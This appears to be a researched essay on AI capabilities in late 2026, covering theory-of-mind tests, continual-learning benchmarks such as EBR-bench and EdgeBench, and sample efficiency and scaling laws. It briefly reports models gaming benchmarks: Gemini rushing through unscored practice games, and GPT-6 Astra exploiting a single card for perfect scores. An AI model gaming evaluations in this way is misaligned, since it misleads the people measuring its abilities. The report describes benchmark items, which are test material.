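| GPT-3, January 2022 | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 95% | 75% |

Much of GPT-3.5's success seems to have come from predicting that the person in such a story would be wrong. GPT-4 did far better than that strategy would allow. It scored 75%, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies, and researchers usually mark children less strictly.

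### Comparing models with people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people. The five tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories" about things like misdirection. The researchers wrote new items for each published test in case the models had memorised the old ones. Models and people were both almost perfect on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but worse on faux pas.

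In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful to Jill, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it answered that the story didn't specify this. When the researchers instead asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. They concluded that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it, perhaps because of training meant to stop it making things up.

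Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It scored higher than people on the faux pas test, where the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. But when the researchers rewrote the stories to imply that the speaker did know, its answers didn't change the way people's did. Its high score probably came from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know.

The team also gave Ullman-style alterations to 757 people, who failed on half of them. So the alterations are less trivial than the title of Ullman's paper suggests, although models did significantly worse than people, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it.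 This failure is partly a lack of common sense about objects, as Kosinski had suspected.

### Tests that resist memorised answers

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar et al., 2023) replaced stories with 256 conversations that people leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others about her new golden retriever. The test asks, in several formats, what breed Kailey would think the dog is, who could name the breed, and who knows that it is a golden retriever. Every answer depends on who was present at the time, so someone who has followed the conversation should get them all right. The wrong answers also share more words with the conversation than the right ones, which penalises simple word-matching.

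People answered every question in a FANToM set correctly 87.5% of the time, though volunteers were given only 32 sets. GPT-4 did so 26.6% of the time using a chain of thought, and a much smaller model trained on other FANToM conversations did so 53.7% of the time. The smaller model did about as well as people on individual question types, but its answers were less consistent with one another.

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested separately whether models can state what a person knows and whether they can use that to predict and judge the person's behaviour. They wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with help from language models, and three people checked each story. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould and whether she will pay for the can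 or report the mould. It is then told that she paid and has to say whether that was reasonable. A later revision of the paper added newer models.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
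| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 10% means the model consistently answers from the wrong point of view. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox. Her neighbour sees only the toolbox, but GPT-4o predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control because of the snake.

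The third question is a little unfair, since one could take it to ask whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea, but that ambiguity doesn't explain wrong answers to the second. When Gu and colleagues reminded the models of their own answer about Mary's awareness by putting it in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on what she would do rose from 67% to 97%, and its score on whether that was reasonable rose from 25% to 84%. GPT-4o still got only 42% on the last question with the reminder. Telling the models to think step by step helped less.

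### Altered stories and the models of 2025

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude on newly written versions of Ullman's alterations. The models were almost perfect on the standard tests, including stories about what one character thinks another believes. They also got most of the altered container stories right.

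The models did badly on two of the stories in which something moves. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves it to an aquarium. The models mostly answered that Adu would look in the bag when he came back, though he could see the flower as soon as he walked in. They all made the same mistake when the flower had moved from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Claude called the chest story a "classic false belief task" and answered it as one. De Haan and colleagues suspect that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene, but they didn't test people on them. The stories also state that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could mislead a human reader.

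Claude scored 71% on the altered stories when it could think before answering and 50% when it couldn't. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning training makes models better at finding answers they could already reach, much as Yue and colleagues argued about mathematics.

They also reproduce scores from 2025 on a reworded version of ToMi. In its true-belief questions, the person knows where the object is.

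| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |

With more thinking, o3-mini got nearly all the false-belief questions right and most of the true-belief questions wrong, so its average didn't change. It seems to have answered more often as if people were mistaken, without getting better at telling when they were. OpenAI's full o1 did not show this trade-off. On complete sets of FANToM questions, GPT-4o scored 11%, DeepSeek-R1 38% and o1-preview 44%, about half the human score.

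Training on deliberately difficult stories also helps. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama did only slightly better than chance on ExploreToM, which generates such stories. Training on these stories raised accuracy by about 27 points.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

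### What "closed" can mean

People who disagree about whether models have theory of mind are often talking about different levels of success:

1. The model passes the original test.
2. It passes fresh and altered versions, including controls where the usual answer is wrong.
3. It uses the ability when nothing in the question points to it.
4. It reaches its answers by the same mechanism as people.

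Kosinski's first results were about the first level, and Ullman's reply was about the second. So far, a gap has counted as closed once models reach the second level. The third level matters more to someone who uses a model at work. For example, an assistant drafting an email should notice, without being asked what the recipient knows, that the recipient missed yesterday's meeting and won't understand a reference to it.

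### Whether behaviour is enough

Researchers disagree most about the fourth level. Hu and colleagues distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces them. They compare the first to a robot that passes the mirror test. In the test, an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching the dot counts as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be valid for children.

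In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) worry that companies "train away" failures by adding each published example to a model's training. The model then gets that example right without becoming any better at reasoning about minds. They recommend testing openly available models, which don't change after release. They also criticise the sceptics' methods, because altered stories often test memory or knowledge of physics along with theory of mind. They suggest following the example of research on animals, where scientists rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time.

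The argument for judging theory of mind by behaviour goes back to Alan Turing. Kosinski argues that if a machine tracks people's beliefs as well as a person does, it makes little practical difference whether it "really" has theory of mind. Behaviour is also the main evidence anyone has about other people's minds. Ullman replies that we also consider how someone probably arrives at an answer. We have good reason to think that a child who passes the test thinks much as we do, and less reason to think so of a language model.

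Nobody can yet say whether a model has the human mechanism, because psychologists don't agree on what that mechanism is. Some think people use something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Others think people imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that the internal activity of language models carries information about whether a character's belief is true or false. That is more than the robot has, but it doesn't show how the model uses the information.

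The disagreement matters less than it seems for predicting what models will be able to do, because a mechanism that only imitates understanding should fail in unfamiliar situations, and varied enough tests will expose those failures. Hu and colleagues favour training a model on one kind of situation and testing it on another.

### How far the gap has closed, and why

GPT-4 closed the gap at the first level in 2023. By 2025, models had mostly closed it at the second level, but they still failed on some stories with visible objects and were inconsistent about when people hold true beliefs. The 2025 models in these tests had not closed it at the third level. Even GPT-5 gave wrong answers to more than a third of SimpleToM's questions about what someone would do next.

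Size explains part of the progress. GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models solved none of Kosinski's revised tasks. But the versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 that solved 5% and 20% both had 175 billion parameters by his account, so most of that rise probably came from changes in training. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which models tuned to follow instructions could outperform children aged seven to ten, perhaps because this training rewards cooperative communication. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects of size and training for GPT-4, because the company has not published the model's size or how it was trained.

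Scale had mixed results on the applied questions. The larger Llama 3.1 was better than the smaller one at saying what Mary knows and what she will do, but far worse at judging whether she acted reasonably. Reinforcement learning helped more. o1-preview, which has the same base model as GPT-4o, scored 35 points higher than GPT-4o on what people would do and 44 points higher on whether they had acted reasonably. However, the full version of o1 lost most of this gain.

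So the strict reading fits some of the progress on the original stories, while the broad reading fits the later gains better. None of these gains needed a new principle of learning, which also fits the loose reading. But the reminder experiment suggests that 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often had the knowledge they needed and failed to use it, and no prompt that Gu and colleagues tried fixed this for every model.

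## Learning from experience after training

A model can show that it can add, plan or follow a false-belief story within a single conversation. Continual learning can only be seen over several, because the point is whether today's work makes the model better tomorrow without costing it what it already knew. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark created by more than fifty professionals, writes one step of such learning as

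(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

θ stands for the model's parameters, s for whatever the harness stores outside them, such as notes, and e for the new experience. U is the rule that updates θ and s. In today's commercial agents, U normally doesn't change θ, so whatever an agent learns at work has to be stored in s.

### Why the parameters stay fixed

A developer could run another training step after every conversation, but millions of people share the same parameters, so a lesson from one user would change the model for everyone. Giving each user a separate copy would prevent this, but it would cost more, since processing many users' requests together is part of what keeps servers cheap to run. Developers also test a model before release, and those tests apply less and less to a model that keeps changing.

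The other reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. After a few rounds of training on adding two, it got almost none of the problems that involved adding one right.

A network with two parameters is enough to show the cause. Suppose it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both parameters start at 0. The first task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and training raises both parameters equally until each is 1. The second task is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. For the first task's input, the network now outputs 1 instead of 2. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 2 would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the second round of training raised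 w₂.

Large models forget too. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Ordinary retraining cut its score on those questions by 89%, and a popular method that trains only a small add-on cut it by 71%. Updating only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts cut it by 11%. Other remedies include mixing old examples in with the new ones and penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. These methods can reduce forgetting a good deal, at least over short sequences of lessons.

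### Long context, notes and retraining

Developers mostly work around the problem, and the simplest way is to keep everything in the context window. Until recently, models often overlooked things in very long texts. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on an OpenAI test that involves finding the right one of eight similar passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. Finding things is therefore much less of a problem now, but the window still fills up. In Epoch AI's board-game test, described below, models fill a 250,000-token window several times during a single game that takes an experienced person two to four hours. The contents of the window also don't carry over to the next session.

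Learning a passage takes more than being able to find it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test of whether systems can also update outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old ones, and recall a fact that is only implicitly relevant. Recalling such a fact poses much the same difficulty as the mouldy Pringles example, where models could identify what Mary had seen but didn't use that information.

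The second workaround is written notes with compaction. When the window is nearly full, the system replaces the earlier text with a summary, and the agent can also keep files of lessons. Anything left out of the summary and files is lost, and a wrong note can mislead the agent for a long time. A correct note can also do harm if the agent retrieves it for the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studied agents that repaired code over twelve rounds and saved skills as they went. It kept the saved skills the same and changed only which kinds of task could retrieve them. That alone determined whether a skill useful for one kind of task raised or lowered overall performance.

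The third is periodic retraining, in which developers release a new version every few months, trained on newer material. This does change the parameters, and it can spread a lesson to every copy at once. But the copies get the lesson late, and many lessons should not be shared with every user. A law firm that has spent a year teaching an assistant how its partners like their contracts does not want rival firms to benefit from that work.

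### Patel's case

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that these workarounds fall short in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to rewrite transcripts, pick clips and help with essays for his podcast. He rated them about five out of ten at these jobs, which should suit them because they involve almost nothing but reading and writing. It bothered him that the models didn't improve. A human editor might start lower but would get better by noticing what the audience liked, thinking about mistakes and picking up small efficiencies. Patel thinks people are useful at work more because they learn this way than because of their raw intelligence.

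Patel's analogy is a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never held a saxophone either. No pupil will play well just from reading the instructions, however good they become. Patel conceded that models do adapt within a session. When he worked with one on an essay, paragraph by paragraph, its suggestions were good by the end, but it lost what it had learned when the session closed. He doubted that a summary would preserve much of this outside fields like programming, where the work is text.

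Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person. He expected large effects if that happened, because copies of a model doing every job in the economy could pool what they learned.

In December 2025, Patel added an argument from how the laboratories spend their money, in *Thoughts on AI progress*. They were paying for huge numbers of training environments in which models practise particular skills, like using a browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that most of this spending is wasted if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if the laboratories are right to expect to need it, a human-like learner is not close. In one of his examples, a biologist said her work included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that this was a standard problem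 that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because a human assistant doesn't need a special training programme for each small part of a job that differs from one laboratory to the next.

The spending argument is weaker than the one about editors. People go to school even though they can learn on the job, and teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having millions of copies each discover it. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. A laboratory may also pay for training environments because it needs a product this year, whatever it believes about the next five years. The spending therefore reflects what companies need now, and is only weak evidence of how far off a better learner is.

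### The reply that models may not need it

Dario Amodei doubted that this was a barrier when Patel put the problem to him in February 2026. He thought that generalisation from pretraining and reinforcement learning might cover most of what people learn on the job, and that the context window could cover much of the rest. A person might take days or weeks to read a million tokens. He regarded longer windows as an engineering problem, since developers have to train the model on long inputs and store them, but don't need a new idea. He also thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning itself within a year or two.

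Amodei's best example is programming. A new engineer needs months to get to know a large codebase, whereas a model can read the relevant parts before each task. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs to know is already written down in the code. An editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy mostly isn't written down. Amodei thought a capable enough system could work out a good deal of it from past episodes and how people responded to them.

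Amodei also disputed the argument about training environments, saying that laboratories are not trying to cover every skill. GPT-2 generalised better than earlier models because its training text was so varied, and he expects varied reinforcement learning to work in the same way. Pretraining gives some precedent, since GPT-3 learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt by predicting varied text, without being programmed to do so. Training on thousands of long tasks, such as work in Excel, might likewise teach a model how to learn as well as how to do those tasks. Early discoveries help later on in many of them, so the model could learn to explore, keep useful notes and consult them.

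A testable prediction is that models with more of this training will improve more from practice at a task they have never seen, while their parameters stay fixed.

### Thirty games without improvement

Epoch AI designed a test called EBR-bench to measure this. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game played mostly with cards in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and it needs little visual reasoning. The test covers the first five in-game days of a longer campaign, in which a player can reach 21 objectives.

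Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played the game up to 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch encouraged them to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat. An experienced human player had reached 20 of the 21 objectives.

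Much of the trouble was with fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so a player who takes less fatigue gets more turns.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models also explored little. Before each game the player builds a deck, and the strongest decks may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. The main choices alone allow 32 types of deck, but the models kept returning to a few. Opus 4.8 tried fewer types than the older Opus 4.1. At one point, Gemini ended four practice games as fast as it could to get to the ones that counted.

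Telling the models what they would otherwise have had to learn didn't help much either. With a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of, they reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later had a larger effect. Newer models scored better than those from a year before, but only because they started with higher scores.

### What changed between July and October

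Generality Labs, an auditing firm hired by Epoch, reviewed the first version of the test at the end of July. It thought the game was very well constructed but was less happy with it as a test of continual learning. The models could learn only through notes and compaction summaries, and the auditors thought the set-up made poor use of both. Models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes about particular games. The auditors wanted Epoch to make the models reorganise their notes regularly and to warn them before each compaction. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that Epoch declined because it wants to measure, among other things, how well a model looks after its notes without prompting.

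The criticism was partly justified, because the settings affected scores substantially. Compacting the context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the end of the full window raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Both shifts are about as large as the effect of the first strategy guide. The flat line in July therefore partly reflected the specific models and harness used.

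Epoch meanwhile introduced a better measure of learning. It takes the best of the last two games in a ten-game run and subtracts the best score in a separate run of only two games, where the model has to do well at once. Three invented models show why this matters:

| Invented model | Best score, two games | Best score after ten games | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 11 | 11 | 0 |
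| C | 6 | 11 | 5 |

B and C would tie on a leaderboard, although only C benefited from practice. Both runs are scored on the better of two games, so a model cannot earn a learning score just by having more chances to get lucky.

Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch also paid fifteen people to play under similar conditions, for up to 60 hours each. Two dropped out, and the best of the remaining thirteen reached all 21 objectives. People's learning scores aren't quite comparable with the models', because Epoch couldn't make people forget the game and start again. It instead compared their last two scored games with their first two. This may overstate what they learned, because they knew the early games didn't count.

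Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* staff page, it got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card that lets a player bypass much of the travel and fatigue. The best human player and earlier models had also used the card, but none of those models had exploited it as fully. On 22 September Epoch banned the card, arguing that the test should measure skill at the whole game instead of whether a model can find one trick.

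The ban is reasonable if the aim is to keep measuring progress, but it is a little harsh, because Epoch had criticised models in July for exploring too few strategies and Astra had found the best one known. However, a perfect score doesn't show whether Astra found the trick through play or by studying the cards before its first game, and only finding it through play would be learning from practice.

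The learning scores are better evidence. At the time of the audit, they were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting reached five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other frontier models reached two to three more. Epoch found that more capable models took better notes. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so this is roughly what one would expect from Amodei's reply.

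This learning is still modest. Epoch had also tried runs of 18 games but dropped them because the extra practice made little difference, whereas a person may need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers. The gain of five objectives is the best result from one setting, so the two or three that other models gained is a safer estimate.

### A second game

It is easy to mistake better models for models that learn from experience. Results on Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player climbs a tower while building a deck of cards, are an example. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduced Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark in October. The best models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models struggled to win at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

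These win rates compare newer models with older ones. They don't show a model getting better from one game to the next, and the game has been popular for years, with plenty of strategy advice online. SpireClimb is good evidence of rapid progress at long strategic tasks, but testing for continual learning would require something like Epoch's two-game comparison.

Amber Eye, a hobby project that updates its own parameters as AlphaZero does, certainly did learn the game by playing it. It started with almost no knowledge of the rules. 8e9f reports in *Amber Eye* that it won 90 of 100 games at a very hard setting after about 13.8 million practice games, which took a desktop computer a month. An employee can't attempt anything that many times, so this kind of learning helps little where experience is slow or expensive.

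### Progress within a single long task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, measures whether agents improve while working on a single long task. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. An agent can work on each for at least 12 hours, testing its work as it goes and submitting versions to a separate program that scores them against hidden criteria. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task.

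The team plotted the best score so far against time, averaged over all tasks, and found that it closely followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. A rough fit to those three scores gives an S_max of about 55, a t_mid of under 50 minutes and a β of about 0.9. On that curve, another twelve hours would add only about two points.

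ByteDance's explanation starts from the idea that the parts of a task are linked, so that solving one makes its neighbours easier. If x is the share of the attainable score an agent already has, its progress should depend both on x, what it can build on, and on 1 − x, what is left to do. This gives

dx ÷ d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

which has the S-curve as its solution. Time enters as a logarithm on the assumption that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. The fit is impressive, with an R² of 0.998, but it supports this particular explanation less than it might seem to. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39. Averaging also hides how uneven the work is. In one task, an agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, of which 27 improved its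 best score noticeably, and the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in jumps.

An agent's best score so far can never fall, and it tends to rise even if the agent just keeps guessing. To separate the effect of experience from that of repeated guessing, one experiment compared Opus 4.8 working continuously for twelve hours on each of 17 tasks with Opus 4.8 making six separate two-hour attempts, with nothing carried over between them. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1, so accumulated experience added about seven points. A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, agents with a window of a million tokens scored 4.4 points higher after twelve hours than those with 200,000, although both could save files.

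EdgeBench's most quoted finding is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. To separate faster learning from better first attempts, EdgeBench used 18 tasks on which models' first attempts were about equally poor, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. The comparison is fair, but it covers only seven months, and a score with a maximum can't keep doubling for long.

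All of this progress is within a single task. EdgeBench doesn't test whether an agent that has spent twelve hours on one problem would be any better at the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline in the benchmark's puzzle games, but this too is progress within a task. EBR-bench comes closer to Patel's concern, since the model has to carry lessons from one playthrough to the next, but every playthrough is of the same game.

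### From one task to the next

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents carry lessons across a series of related problems. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer queries per question. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

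The researchers ran each system twice, once with its memory of earlier problems and once without, and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. The best real result was also about 25%.

| How the system remembers | Model | Average gain |
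|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code, with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
| Mem0, which retrieves saved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than using systems designed to manage memory. Keeping the whole history did beat the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it when both used the same model, and the margins of error are wide. The systems improved clearly at forecasting sales, but their memories hardly helped in a poker game or in studies of disease. A common failure was to reach a wrong conclusion early and keep it despite feedback.

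Asawa and colleagues also separated gains within a stretch of similar problems from gains that survived a change in conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted quickly but kept almost none of its gains when conditions changed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad adapted more slowly but kept more. Researchers who study learning in networks call this the trade-off between plasticity and stability, and it seems to appear here even though the models' parameters don't change. Both models date from the first half of 2026, before learning scores on EBR-bench rose.

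*AGENTCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, also tests what carries over from one task to another, in coding, research and language tasks. It plans some task sequences so that a solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from an earlier task will be useful later, and leaves this to chance in others. Only the planned sequences clearly separated good memory designs from bad ones. On the others, memory often brought little benefit and sometimes made agents worse. Real jobs lie somewhere in between, since one day's work resembles the last but nobody has arranged for earlier tasks to contain the answers to later ones.

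The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, looks most like a job. Each of its 120 tasks puts an agent in a professional role and gives it five assignments, each of which it must pass to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* treats these numbers as a sign of how hard sustained learning is. But an agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete all five in about 24% of tasks. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish a failure to learn from a steady 25% error rate.

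*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, is much harsher. It divides human cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each and gives GPT-5 a total of 57. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing new long-term memories, as GPT-4 had. The paper treats long context windows as a way of hiding the lack of such memory, not as a form of it. By that standard, Opus 5.5 could take excellent notes on Earthborne Rangers and still deserve a low mark. An employer who only wants the work to improve would give it a higher one. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its score can't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

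### Algorithms that never stop learning

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks it is a mistake to train an AI system first and put it to work afterwards. In October 2026 he and his collaborator Khurram Javed argued for learning algorithms that never stop updating. They had given one reason in a 2024 paper on what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is so much larger than any agent in it that no agent can learn everything beforehand, however much training it gets. They argue that an agent should instead use its limited capacity to learn about the part of the world it is dealing with now, and keep adapting as that part changes. More computing power would not remove the need to keep learning, because other agents in the world would get more computing power too.

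The big world hypothesis contradicts the premise of Amodei's reply, which is that enough varied training can prepare a model for nearly any job, leaving only details to learn at work. If the hypothesis is right, those details make up most of the job, and a model would have to learn them after training.

Ordinary training methods are badly suited to what Sutton and Javed want, partly because networks forget what they learned earlier and partly because they gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of small image-recognition tasks, one after another. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% near the beginning to 77% by the two-thousandth, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. Resetting a few of the least useful units at every step prevented this decline. This is a small change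 to a standard algorithm, and the researchers tested it on networks that were tiny compared with language models.

None of the benchmarks described here tested a language model that updates its own parameters while it works. They measure how much models can achieve with notes and long contexts, and on EBR-bench this improved noticeably between July and October 2026 without a new principle of learning. This favours the loose reading. It is harder to say whether it also favours the broad one, since the companies haven't disclosed how they trained the models that take better notes. Ten board games or twelve hours of work is also very little compared with the months over which Patel's editor gets better. If the gains from notes continue to level off after ten games, as they did in Epoch's longer runs, Sutton and Javed's kind of algorithm will look much more necessary than it does now.

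## Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People can learn a lot from little data. A child who has heard a few tens of millions of words can hold a conversation, and a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. Critics have long said that language models lack this efficiency.

Sample efficiency can refer to how much data it takes to train a model or how much experience a trained model needs to master something new. Broadly, by late 2026 the leading models did terribly on the first measure and very well on the second.

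### What a child hears and what a model reads

A child takes in fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an openly available model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or about 270,000 times the child's total.

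Part of the difference is that the model learns much more. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and dialects, along with medicine, law and a lot of code. Learning grammar alone seems to take far less text. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning models trained on at most 100 million words and scored higher on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions.

Children also learn through their senses. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. But most of those bytes are repetitive, because a kitchen looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason well, so sight can't explain most of the difference in sample efficiency.

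A stronger objection is that evolution has shaped a child's brain, so it doesn't start out blank. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it fits into 750 megabytes, while Qwen3's training text takes up something like 140 terabytes. A child therefore can't inherit many facts, but could easily inherit a very good way of learning, which may be what the models are missing.

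### A larger model can't replace missing data

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models in 2022 to find out how prediction error depends on model size and data. They described the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from limited model size and limited data.

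In 2024 Besiroglu and three co-authors recovered the data points from one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. DeepMind's margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

An infinitely large model would remove the term with N but leave the term with D unchanged.

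| Training tokens | Error from limited data | Loss, 70 billion parameters | Loss, infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million (about a child's total) | 2.47 | 4.37 | 4.29 |
| 10 billion | 0.46 | 2.36 | 2.28 |
| 300 billion (GPT-3) | 0.13 | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 0.02 | 1.92 | 1.84 |

An infinitely large network trained on only as much text as a child encounters would still predict text far worse than a 70-billion-parameter network trained on as much text as GPT-3. Halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes nearly seven times as much data.

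The top and bottom rows are well outside the range of 5 to 500 billion tokens that DeepMind tested. The data term remains at any model size partly because the researchers chose a formula with separate terms for size and data. The constants also describe one way of training, in which the model mostly sees each piece of text once, and a better method could have better constants.

### Getting more from the same text

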